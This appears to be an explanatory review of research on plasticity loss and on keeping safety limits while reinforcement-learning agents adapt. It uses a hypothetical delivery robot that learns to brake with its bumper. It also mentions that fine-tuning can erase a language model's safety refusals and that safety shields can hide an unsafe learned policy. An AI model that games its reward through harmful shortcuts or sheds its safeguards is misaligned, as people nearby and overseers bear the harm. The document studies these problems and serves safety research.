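After 500 deliveries the old network was still 5 points ahead of the fresh one, thanks to skills it learned on other floors, but after 2,000 it is 22 points behind. This 22-point gap measures its loss of plasticity on the task, which a shorter test would have missed. The fresh network gained 79 points and the old one 17, but comparing these gains would exaggerate the loss because the old network started 40 points higher and had less room to improve. The test also needs several runs of each network, as in AlphaTest.

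### How researchers established the effect

Researchers in psychology first showed loss of plasticity around 2000, in networks that predate deep learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it systematically in modern networks. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. On each task the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a falling score means that the network is learning less well. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixel values.

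Another of their experiments directly compared a network trained on a growing set of classes with one trained from scratch on the same pictures. The first network received five new classes at a time until it had all 100, and training continued on the old classes too. It did better at first, but its lead began to shrink after 40 classes, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the other network's. Plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so an evaluator has to run a long sequence to rule it out.

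The experiment closest to the slippery floor used a simulated four-legged "ant" that earns reward for moving forward efficiently. The friction between its feet and the ground changed every 2 million time steps. With PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the AlphaTest experiments, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. With constant friction, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. An agent can therefore lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment, because the data it learns from changes with its behaviour. This link between behaviour and data also makes failures harder to diagnose, since an old network may learn badly from its data or explore too little to collect useful data. Training the old network and a fresh one on the same recorded experience would help distinguish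 these causes.

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examined agents that learn only from data collected by their current policy, as PPO does. The main test used small mazes with blue jewels to collect and red ones to avoid. Training ran for ten rounds, with one of three kinds of shift between rounds.

- In the permute condition, the researchers shuffled the agent's input in a new way each round.
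- In the window condition, they replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones.
- In the expand condition, they added 100 new mazes and kept the old ones.

The experiments compared a network that kept its weights from round to round with one whose weights were completely reset each time. The continuing network fell behind under the permute and window shifts. Under the expand shift, it benefited somewhat from earlier training but did worse on mazes it had never seen. The window result is the most worrying for a deployed agent because the new mazes came from the same source as the old ones. A robot that moves to another ordinary office building each month faces a similar kind of change.

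Most of these tests change the task all at once. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits and then assigned new labels. After 50 such changes, its training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Steps of 50% helped only partly. They conclude that existing benchmarks may exaggerate the problem and should control how abrupt each change is. However, Dohare and colleagues found that errors rose even in a problem where only one input bit flipped at a time, so gradual change isn't always harmless. It is sensible to match the speed of change in the test to the deployment, where polish can change overnight but wheels wear down over months.

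### Warning signs inside the network

The direct test needs a full training run for every new task, so researchers have looked for signs of lost learning ability that can be measured on a single checkpoint. A network learns by following its gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would reduce the error fastest. Most proposed indicators measure something that could weaken or misdirect this process.

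**Inactive units.** A network consists of many small units, each of which outputs a number. In a common design, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If it outputs zero for every example, it receives no gradient and its incoming weights stop learning. A widely used score compares each unit with its layer:

activity score = the unit's average absolute output / the average for all units in its layer

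A unit is dormant if its score is below a small threshold, such as 0.01.

**Effective rank of the features.** The features are the outputs of a hidden layer. If many units respond in nearly the same way, the layer gives later learning little to work with. The evaluator records the features for many examples and calculates how strongly they vary in each independent direction (the singular values of the table of features). With pₖ as direction k's share of the total,

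effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

**Weight size** is the average absolute weight, or the square root of the sum of all squared weights. *SingularClip* (2026) explains how growing weights can slow learning. In a network whose output stays the same when all its weights grow by the same factor, doubling the weights halves the gradient, so each update has less effect.

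**Gradient size** is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient values. When it is near zero, training is hardly changing the network.

As the networks in Dohare and colleagues' experiments lost plasticity, more units became inactive, weights grew and effective rank fell. In a test with shuffled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units were inactive after 800 tasks. But dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches units off, increased the loss of plasticity without worsening these three indicators, so an evaluator who relied on them would have missed the difference.

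Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) measured how well such indicators predict later learning in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They saved many checkpoints during long training and trained each one further on a new task. They measured learning as the proportional fall in error, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as more than a fall from 2.0 to 1.5. For each pair of checkpoints, they checked whether the indicator correctly predicted which would learn better. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for a single further training step, where guessing would score 50%.

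| Indicator | Slowly changing number-prediction task | Shuffled digits | Shuffled clothing images, after training on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67.1 | 34.6 | 53.4 |
| Effective rank | 69.8 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Squared gradient size | not reported | not reported | 96.5 |
| Optimization readiness | 98.7 | 90.6 | 97.1 |

The share of active units did worse than guessing on the shuffled digits, possibly in part because ties count as wrong answers. Optimization readiness, Wang and colleagues' own measure, divides the squared gradient size by the current error, then multiplies the result by how consistent the gradient is from one small batch of data to the next.

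Much of the gradient measures' success comes from using correct answers from the new task. The other two indicators in the table need only the inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that this difference can matter by constructing a network that scores well on effective rank but can't learn a particular task at all. With 100 inputs, its effective rank would be 98, but the task depends entirely on directions that its features don't cover. Their experiments used supervised learning with very small networks, so the high percentages may not carry over to a robot.

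Juliani and Ash found no significant correlation between gradient size and plasticity in their mazes, though weight size and the number of dead units did correlate with plasticity. Wang and colleagues measured the gradient on the new task before learning began, whereas Juliani and Ash compared agents given different remedies at the end of ten rounds.

Newer results also conflict on individual indicators. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports that, in two suites of simple video games, the best-performing methods tended to have a higher effective rank and fewer dormant units. But in *PRIME* (2026), which trains groups of drones to provide emergency communications, the unmodified baseline had a higher rank, about 9 to 10 against 7, and no better policy. Periodic resets kept dormant units at 10–18%, compared with 40–45% in the baseline, but a variant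 with equally few dormant units still had an abrupt drop in reward.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out another way weight size can mislead. Many developers use a penalty that steadily shrinks weights. Dormant units receive no gradient to counteract it, so their weights keep shrinking, and a low average weight size can be a sign of a dying network.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source software for running such comparisons in reinforcement learning. The software includes more than 13 remedies and six indicators, but the paper describes accurate measurement of plasticity as an open question. One test gives the agent a new video-game level every 2 million steps. Another has a simulated dog learn to stand, walk, run and trot, with a million steps for each. All six indicators describe the network or its updates, so an evaluator would still have to add the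 comparison with a fresh network and a count of safety violations.

### Equal scores at release, unequal learning afterwards

Developers often train a policy on recorded data first and let it learn from live experience later. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether too much training on recorded data harms this later learning. The researchers trained policies to move a simulated ant through a maze, using between 250,000 and 2 million training steps on the same recorded data. The resulting policies had similar scores, so a release test based on performance would not have distinguished them. But policies trained longer on recorded data had fewer active units and improved less with live experience. Those trained for 1 or 2 million steps hardly improved at all. These results come from 20 runs per setting, but only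 one maze.

The correlation doesn't show that inactive units caused the failure, since longer training changes other things too. Replacing the network gives stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues' method, REFIT, starts a new policy network with random weights and trains it to copy the old policy's actions on the recorded data. Half of the new network's units usually stay frozen during copying, so they keep their initial random weights. All the units can then learn from live experience. The table gives total scores on six tasks after live learning.

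| Policy network at the start of live learning | Total score |
|---|---|
| Old network | 362.0 |
| New random network | 401.6 |
| New network that has copied the old policy | 445.4 |
| The same, with half its units frozen during copying | 471.7 |

Comparing the old network with the random one is close to the direct test, except that both agents kept the old network for estimating future reward. The random network scored higher overall but lower in one of the two mazes, 71.2 to 76.2. Copying the old behaviour first gave better results than starting from nothing. REFIT did almost as well when the researchers restored the old policy's amount of randomness, so the extra exploration that comes with a new network doesn't seem to explain most of the gain.

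Across 16 tasks, REFIT raised the total score by 35.4% with one learning algorithm and 20.3% with another, but results varied widely between tasks. A single puzzle task accounts for a quarter of the 35.4% gain, and with the other algorithm the score on one running task fell from 65.3 to 51.1. None of these figures measures violations, which could rise in situations missing from the recorded data because the new network hasn't been trained to copy the old one's cautious behavior there.

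### Testing the remedies

A remedy for plasticity loss changes a working policy, so it needs its own safety test. The clearest case is a complete reset, which gives the agent a fresh network and removes everything the old one had learned. Developers usually keep the stored experience so the agent can relearn from it, but the agent acts badly until then. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, warn that these periodic collapses in performance can break safety constraints in uses such as self-driving cars.

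One method keeps several networks and resets them one at a time. Each network suggests an action, and the one that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each suggestion. The agent usually picks an action with a high estimate, so it seldom follows a newly reset network. When combined with an algorithm that limits safety violations, this method led to fewer violations during training than ordinary resets did. An evaluator should therefore count violations from each reset until performance recovers.

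Developers can also reset only part of a network. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a method called ReDo, which resets dormant units, and a newer one that chooses units by the size of their gradients. *FIRE* (2026) describes a method that adjusts whole layers and aims to balance new learning against old skills, with proofs that link the adjustment to fewer dormant units and a higher effective rank. Given Wang and colleagues' counterexample, a network treated this way still needs the direct test. Partial resets can also fail. In Juliani and Ash's mazes, resetting the final layer didn't solve the problem under any of the three shifts. A method called plasticity injection, which adds a fresh final layer beside the old one, did worse than no remedy.

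Regularisation works more gently, by pulling the weights towards zero or towards their starting values throughout training. A related method, shrink and perturb, shrinks every weight and adds a little randomness:

new weight = (1 − β) × current weight + β × a fresh random weight

Juliani and Ash used β = 0.5 when they applied this between rounds, which halves the network's learned weights all at once. In the "soft" version, they used β = 0.000001 after every update. The soft version worked best overall when combined with a technique that rescales the signals in each layer. It also avoids a sudden large change to the network while a robot is in use, and developers don't need to know when the environment has changed.

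In Dohare and colleagues' constant-friction test, too much regularisation kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour. The effect of regularisation also depends on the network's design. Liu and Mou found that the same penalty on large weights kept one image network's training accuracy nearly perfect but did not slow the decline in a simpler network. An evaluator therefore can't approve a remedy just because it worked on another network.

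Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues introduced, replaces a few little-used units at a time. After each update, it does the following.

1. It updates every unit's usefulness, a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The old average counts for 99% and the newest value for 1%.
2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge.
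3. When a replacement is due, it picks the least useful remaining unit in the layer and gives it new random incoming weights.
4. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit has no effect until it has learned something.

The method rarely replaces units. In the 512-unit final layer of one image network, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates, and that network showed no loss of plasticity through all 100 classes. With the ant, the researchers combined the method with a slight penalty on large weights, because performance was otherwise very sensitive to the settings. This kept the ant learning through the changes in friction with little or no loss.

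The way the method judges usefulness may create a safety problem. Suppose one of the delivery robot's units responds only when a child runs out of a doorway. After 300 updates without such an event, the unit's usefulness score has fallen by 95%, and it becomes a candidate for replacement. The experiments focused on new learning and did not test for this problem. An evaluator could test for it by running the same set of rare emergencies before and after a long period without any. The boundary-state tests used on Super Mario agents would work well here.

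### Does more plasticity make an agent safer?

Plasticity matters for safety because an agent sometimes has to learn a new safe response quickly. On polished tiles, for example, the robot must start braking earlier. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that safety depends on whether an agent can recover safe behaviour within the time available, because slow adaptation can lead to a burst of violations. His system looks at earlier changes after which violations quickly fell to an acceptable level, and uses them to estimate how large a change the agent can handle. If it predicts a larger change, it restricts the agent's actions. In a simulated motorway-merging task, this reduced violations shortly after traffic conditions changed. He does not present the estimate as a full measure of plasticity, but it is arguably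 closer to what a safety evaluator needs than a measure of how well reward recovers, because it is based on the recovery of safe behaviour.

A rigid agent is also hard to correct. Suppose the robot has learned to brake with its bumper, and its developers then add a penalty for hard contacts. If the network can no longer learn, the penalty may do little to change this habit. Freezing the agent wouldn't remove the habit either.

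Plasticity could make the robot less safe because its reward ignores collisions. A network that learns quickly may discover bumper braking in a day, while a rigid one might never discover it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) reports that, under strong environmental change, agents without safety constraints earned high reward and committed substantially more violations than constrained ones. This supports the concern only indirectly, because the experiment varied the constraints and not the agents' plasticity.

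The two arguments are compatible. Plasticity helps an agent learn whatever its training favours, so its effect on safety depends largely on whether that training penalises harm. Huang and colleagues' policies suggest a test. An evaluator could take two versions of the robot that have equal delivery scores and equal contact counts, but differ greatly in how well they learn new tasks. Each version would adapt to the polished floor twice, once with a penalty for hard contacts and once without, while the evaluator counts every contact. If the more plastic version makes more contacts than the other without the penalty and fewer with it, both arguments hold for this robot. An evaluator with time for only half the experiment should do the runs with the penalty, because they show whether the developers can still train a dangerous habit out of the robot.

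## Does a controller keep to its safety limits while it adapts?

A penalty for hard contacts encourages the delivery robot to drive carefully, but it doesn't ensure that the robot stays within its contact limit while learning a new floor or drives safely when it returns to an old one. Coursey and colleagues tested for both problems, using their damaged robots and their robot arm beside a coffee mug. Their experiments are the most direct on this question, but several of their conclusions are stronger than the results in their tables support.

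### The requirement as a formula

Coursey and colleagues treat each version of the environment as a task. The agent practises on one task at a time and doesn't choose the order. While it works on task τ, it should find a policy π that meets three requirements:

maximise V(π, τ)

subject to V(π, κ) ≥ V(πκ, κ) − ε, for every earlier task κ

and Cⱼ(π, κ) ≤ dⱼ(κ), for every kind of cost j and every task κ, earlier or current

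The first line is ordinary reinforcement learning. V(π, τ) is the total reward the agent can expect on the current task, with later rewards counting for less. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

The second line limits forgetting. πκ is the best policy the agent obtained on the earlier task κ, and the agent's current policy may do worse on that task by at most ε. If the delivery robot reached 95 punctual deliveries on dry tiles and ε is 10, it must still make at least 85 there after learning to drive on polish.

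The third line is the safety requirement, where Cⱼ(π, κ) is the expected total of one kind of cost and dⱼ(κ) is its limit. The limit applies to earlier tasks too, so a robot that drives gently on polish but recklessly on dry tiles violates it. The delivery robot that learned to brake with its bumper made 90 deliveries on dry tiles, which met the requirement in the second line, but it violated the safety requirement.

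The third line limits only the average cost, so the robot could meet it even if it were very unsafe on one day in twenty and safe on the rest. The formula also discounts later costs, so a collision at the end of a drive counts for less than one at the start. The experimental results use undiscounted costs, which makes more sense for safety.

### The benchmarks and the methods

All three benchmarks are simulations.

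| Benchmark | What changes | Cost at each time step | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged HalfCheetah | A two-legged runner loses and regains its front or back leg | 1 if it runs faster than 3.21 metres per second | 8 of 1 million steps |
| Damaged Ant | A four-legged robot loses and regains its front or back pair of legs | 1 if it runs faster than 2.62 metres per second | 8 of 1 million steps |
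| Safe Continual World | An arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three | The tilt of a coffee mug, in degrees | 6 of 2 million steps |

The mug stands at a random spot between the arm and its goal, and the agent knows the mug's position. The agent receives a penalty of 90 for every step the mug lies on its side. Each attempt lasts 500 steps and continues after the mug falls, so knocking it over at the start can lead to a total penalty of about 45,000.

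Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) deliberately chose drastic changes in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, having found that one policy could handle every version of a robot when only its mass or friction changed. That is mildly encouraging for a robot on slippery tiles, although the simulated ant that lost plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' experiment did worse after each change in friction.

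The 2026 study compares eight learning algorithms:

- PPO, the standard algorithm, has no protection against either violations or forgetting.
- CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are safe-learning methods. CPO looks for policy updates that it predicts will keep the cost under the limit. PPO-Lag penalises cost by an amount that grows while the cost is too high. CPPO-PID adjusts this penalty according to how far the cost is over the limit, how much excess has built up and whether the cost is rising.
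- PPO+EWC and experience replay are continual-learning methods, meant to reduce forgetting. Experience replay takes half the data for each update from a store of up to 5 million earlier steps. It ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.
- Safe EWC and CF-EWC are Coursey and colleagues' own attempts to combine the two aims.

Each method was trained from five random seeds on every benchmark it could run on. CPO builds on an older algorithm, TRPO, which may have helped it learn faster on the ant benchmark, so CPO's results don't isolate the effect of its safety mechanism.

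### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces forgetting by making important weights harder to change. When the agent finishes task A, it saves its weights and estimates how much each one mattered. On the next task, B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the usual training error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its saved value. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the importance of the weight. It is large if a small change to the weight would greatly alter how likely the agent is to repeat its actions from task A. (Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the logarithm of those actions' probabilities.)

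Suppose λ is 10 and a weight moves by 0.1. If the weight's importance is 2, the penalty is (10/2) × 2 × 0.1² = 0.1. If its importance is 0.02, the penalty is 0.001, so training mostly changes the less important weights to learn the new task. Each finished task adds another penalty, which may leave the agent less able to learn.

The importance score depends on what the agent did, whether or not it was safe. If the delivery robot braked with its bumper on the old floor, EWC would protect that habit as well. Safe EWC addresses this by changing the reward:

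new reward = reward − β × cost

Coursey and colleagues set β to 5 in all three benchmarks. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged and instead divides each recorded action's contribution to the importance score by one plus the action's cost, so that weights behind costly actions are freer to change. An action taken while the mug lies flat counts for 1/91 of its usual value, but on the running robots, an action taken while speeding still counts for half. If the agent speeds all the time, CF-EWC halves every importance score, which has the same effect as halving λ. It also doesn't push the freed weights towards safer behaviour. On the cheetah, CF-EWC's cost was 6,294, compared with 6,423 for PPO+EWC.

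In another test, Coursey and colleagues added five times the cost to the training error instead of subtracting it from the reward. The published reward, forgetting and cost match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit. They suggest that the new term was too weak compared with the others. A simpler explanation is that it had no effect, because the recorded cost is a fixed number by the time of an update, so adding it to the error doesn't change the gradient.

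### Results on the running robots

The table gives the averages for the cheetah. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the agent's overall improvement. Cost is the average total for one stage of training.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
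| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

PPO earned the highest reward, but its safety cost was about 15 times CPO's. CPO kept its cost low but forgot the most. Safe EWC had the lowest cost, and only experience replay forgot less, because it had learned little.

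In tests by Coursey and colleagues, the safe-learning method CPO forgot heavily, but another, CPPO-PID, forgot no more than PPO or PPO+EWC. On the ant, CPO's forgetting score was 0.303 (lower is better), compared with 0.051 for Safe EWC, 0.013 for CPPO-PID and 0.001 for PPO-Lag. They conclude that safe-learning methods tend to forget heavily, but this may be a weakness of CPO, or of the algorithm underneath it, more than of safe learning in general.

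They also write that adding EWC to PPO generally reduced forgetting. This claim depends on the other two benchmarks, because the average score on the cheetah didn't change. Adding EWC increased the cheetah's drop in reward from 591 to 694 points with the intact body and from 266 to 350 with the front leg missing, but reduced it from 1,124 to 903 with the back leg missing.

Safe EWC's advantage over CPO is also uncertain. With the cheetah's front leg missing, Safe EWC had a cost of 359 and CPO had 39. In the 2025 study by Coursey and colleagues, the order was reversed, with 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. Five runs per method are too few to settle which is safer. The two papers give the same costs for CPO on the ant, so they don't provide independent evidence there. The gap between methods that penalise or limit cost and those that ignore it is much clearer. On the ant, the first group's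 costs ranged from 312 to 1,010 and the second group's from 9,181 to 11,209.

The cost figures are useful for comparing methods, but they probably aren't counts of violations. The measure is defined as the sum of the costs of all training steps. PPO's total with the intact cheetah is about 20,000, which would mean it exceeded the speed limit in only 2% of a million steps. But its final reward implies an average speed above the limit. The totals may instead be sums of averages that the software logged at intervals.

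A more serious gap is that none of the tables shows whether the three safe-learning methods stayed under their cost limit of 25. The tables rank the methods by cost but don't show whether any of them met the third line of the formula.

### The arm and the coffee mug

On the arm's tasks, the researchers measured success instead of reward.

| Method | Success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
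| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost but usually failed its tasks. It closed the tap in 3% of attempts, pushed the button in 39% and never closed the drawer. Coursey and colleagues still judge it the best trade-off between success, forgetting and safety.

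An arm that never moved would do even better on two of those three measures, because it wouldn't touch the mug and would have no skill to forget. It would also satisfy the second and third lines of the formula, because its earlier policies were no better and its cost would be zero. It would do badly only on the first line. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum success rate before comparing costs. Among the methods that usually succeeded, CPO had the lowest cost, but costs varied so much between runs and tasks that this ranking is uncertain.

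The forgetting score is almost meaningless when an agent rarely succeeds. CPPO-PID's success rate changed by no more than about one percentage point on any task. Its score of −0.618 looks like a large improvement between visits only because the calculation divides a tiny change by a tiny overall improvement.

Coursey and colleagues attribute the low success rates to an inherent conflict between safety and the task. Their choice of β may be partly responsible. The 2025 study calculated β = 5 for the running robots by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost. With that value, an agent loses 5 points for each step at which it speeds. With the same β, an agent that knocks over the mug loses 450 points at every step the mug stays down, which could make avoiding the mug more important than learning the task.

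The limit of 25 for the safe-learning methods has a similar problem. The researchers kept it partly because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable. But the formula applies the limit to a sum over time steps, so a mug tilted by 25 degrees would reach it in one step. The experiment is worth repeating with a smaller β and a looser limit before anyone concludes that the arm can't be both careful and useful.

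### Why violations jump when the task changes

The safety-trained method CPO tipped the mug far more each time the button task began, although the rule hadn't changed. Safe EWC showed no such spike, and Coursey and colleagues write that it "effectively maintained its safety constraints" while CPO forgot them.

In their button task, by contrast, CPO's average cost over a whole stage was 8,388, while Safe EWC's was 42,172, about five times as much. CPO also succeeded every time. These costs could be consistent with the earlier results if CPO tipped the mug often but briefly and then stopped, while Safe EWC avoided the peak but kept disturbing the mug. Plain PPO, which had no safety training, had the lowest cost of the three, at 4,296. Perhaps an arm that is good at pushing the button seldom touches the mug on the way. The runs again varied widely.

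Violations may jump when the task changes from the tap to the button because the agent has learned specific movements that reach the tap without tipping the mug, rather than the general rule "don't tip the mug". Reaching the button takes different movements. CPO also relies on cost predictions that it learned on the tap task, and these may be wrong until it has enough experience with the button.

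On this account, the first peak may not be forgetting, since CPO had never practised reaching for the button. The second peak is better evidence of forgetting. An evaluator could test whether the first peak is forgetting by returning the arm to the tap immediately after the change, with learning switched off. If the arm still spared the mug, it would have kept its old safe behaviour but failed to extend it to the new task, so protecting old weights would be the wrong remedy.

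PPO+EWC and Safe EWC have the same problem as CPO. A comparison of costs throughout training showed that both also committed more violations at the start of a task.

Tomashevskiy proposes three measures that can reveal such a peak when a total hides it:

- EarlyViol is the average violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after each change.
- TailViol is the average rate from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after each change.
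- PeakRisk is the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

His own experiment doesn't demonstrate these measures well. In the main test, traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. The unprotected agent's early and late rates were almost the same, at 6.9% and 7.0%. He also doesn't report task reward, so readers can't check whether the safer agents still merged into traffic successfully. The measures would work better on Coursey and colleagues' benchmarks, where each stage lasts at least a million steps.

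*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, recommends testing immediately after each update and again under earlier conditions. It also suggests comparing a fixed system with an updated one, in both stable and changing conditions. For the delivery robot, this comparison would help separate collisions caused by the polish from those caused by what the robot learned.

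### Known changes and soft limits

Coursey and colleagues assume that the time of each task change is known. EWC depends on this because it has to save the old weights and calculate their importance before the new learning begins. The delivery robot isn't told about the polish, and if it doesn't detect the change, its weights may already have adapted to slippery tiles by the time it saves them. Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but to require less adaptation.

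They also treat safety as a soft limit. Violations lower the agent's score or count towards an average, and training continues. This works for a speed limit with some margin, but not for a rule against hitting people.

Evidence from real robots is scarce. Zhou and colleagues describe a method by Josifovski and colleagues (2025) that combines safe learning with a penalty on changing important weights. A policy trains in varied simulations and then adapts on a robot. In the conditions tested, the policy forgot less and kept its average safety costs under control.

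### Blocking unsafe updates and actions

Researchers have tried to enforce hard safety limits by ruling out unsafe behaviour instead of penalising it. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts how far an update can move each weight.

1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels the dangerous actions in every situation of the old task.
2. Software calculates a range for each weight, such that any combination of weights within these ranges makes the agent choose a safe action in all the labelled situations.
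3. The agent learns the new task. Whenever an update pushes a weight out of its range, the software moves it back to the edge.

The proof in step 2 uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. Suppose M actions are safe in some situation, and together they have a probability above M/(M + 1). Then at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1). The most likely action must therefore be safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%.

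Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. Ten agents for each method learned one layout and then adapted to another. All of them solved the new layout. When they were tested again on the old one, only 10% of the agents' routes were safe after ordinary further training, compared with 60% after EWC and 100% after SafeAdapt. EWC can fail because a strong enough reward outweighs its penalty.

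The SafeAdapt guarantee covers only the old task, and it holds only if the agent always takes its most likely action. The agent can still fall into holes while exploring the new layout. The method also has to cover every dangerous situation in advance, which is easy on a four-by-four grid but impractical for a robot with a camera.

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) reports a test on a physical robot that plays air hockey. The researchers trained its policy further on examples and tested several checkpoints, with and without a fixed safety module. With the module, the robot stayed within its limits at every checkpoint and became better at scoring. Without it, the robot kept breaking the limits, even though the training examples were safe. In this test, the safety limits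 didn't have to change when the policy did. They may have to change when the environment does, because a shield that uses a robot's stopping distance on dry tiles could let the robot drive too fast on polish.

Some shields therefore adapt too. The one in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers how the environment's response to actions has changed. It reduced violations in simulation, but it needs data recorded in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that starts very cautiously and allows more as it learns about its surroundings. Its guarantee holds only in environments that fit its assumptions. The method bounds the risk over many training episodes by multiplying the allowed chance of a violation in one episode by the number of episodes. If that chance is 0.1%, the bound reaches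 100% after 1,000 episodes and no longer limits the risk.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* compares fixed safety limits with limits that adapt to current and predicted traffic, such as a longer following distance when the road is busy. It tests them in a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway as conditions change sharply.

| Limits | Violations | Reward |
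|---|---|---|
| None | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adapting the limits removed about two-thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by another 8%. However, the system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them from its sensors.

Shields also make it harder to judge what the agent has learned. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy, and they recommend recording the actions the agent proposes as well as those it carries out. If the delivery robot tried to brake with its bumper more often each week, a good shield might keep the count of hard contacts at zero, but the number of blocked actions would rise.

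## What does further training do to skills and safeguards it was not aimed at?

A shield enforces only the limits that an engineer wrote into it. A trained agent also has useful habits that nobody wrote down, such as waiting for people to leave a lift or, in a language model, refusing to help plan a robbery. Further training can change these habits even when the training has nothing to do with them.

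Developers often adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with answers to copy. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the error that this training reduces as

error = −Σ log p(answer i | request i)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. The sum covers only the examples, so if a firm fine-tunes a model on old customer emails, the error stays the same when the model starts to answer questions about robbing banks. But the training changes weights that the model uses for every request, so it can change those answers too. The model may lose an old habit because no example maintains it, or it may learn something broader from the examples than the firm meant to teach.

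### Skills the agent has stopped practising

A robot or game-playing agent faces a further difficulty because its own behaviour determines which situations it practises in. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into "close" situations, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. One of their examples is a simulated arm that can already pick up objects and now has to open a drawer first. While it practises opening the drawer, it never reaches the object, and it forgets how to pick things up before it has a chance to do so.

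Their largest experiment used NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game. The starting agent was a neural network trained on 115 billion recorded steps of play to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored a little over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Further training with ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, because the agent practised mostly on the first level and quickly lost skill on deeper ones. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original policy, the agent scored over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network.

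The effect of penalising differences between the old and new policies depended on the situations in which they were compared. Kickstarting compares them in situations the agent currently meets, while behavioural cloning uses a stored set. Kickstarting gave the best overall score in NetHack, but it had trouble preserving the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. The agent never reached the puzzle early in training, so kickstarting could not compare the policies there, while behavioural cloning kept training the agent on stored examples of it.

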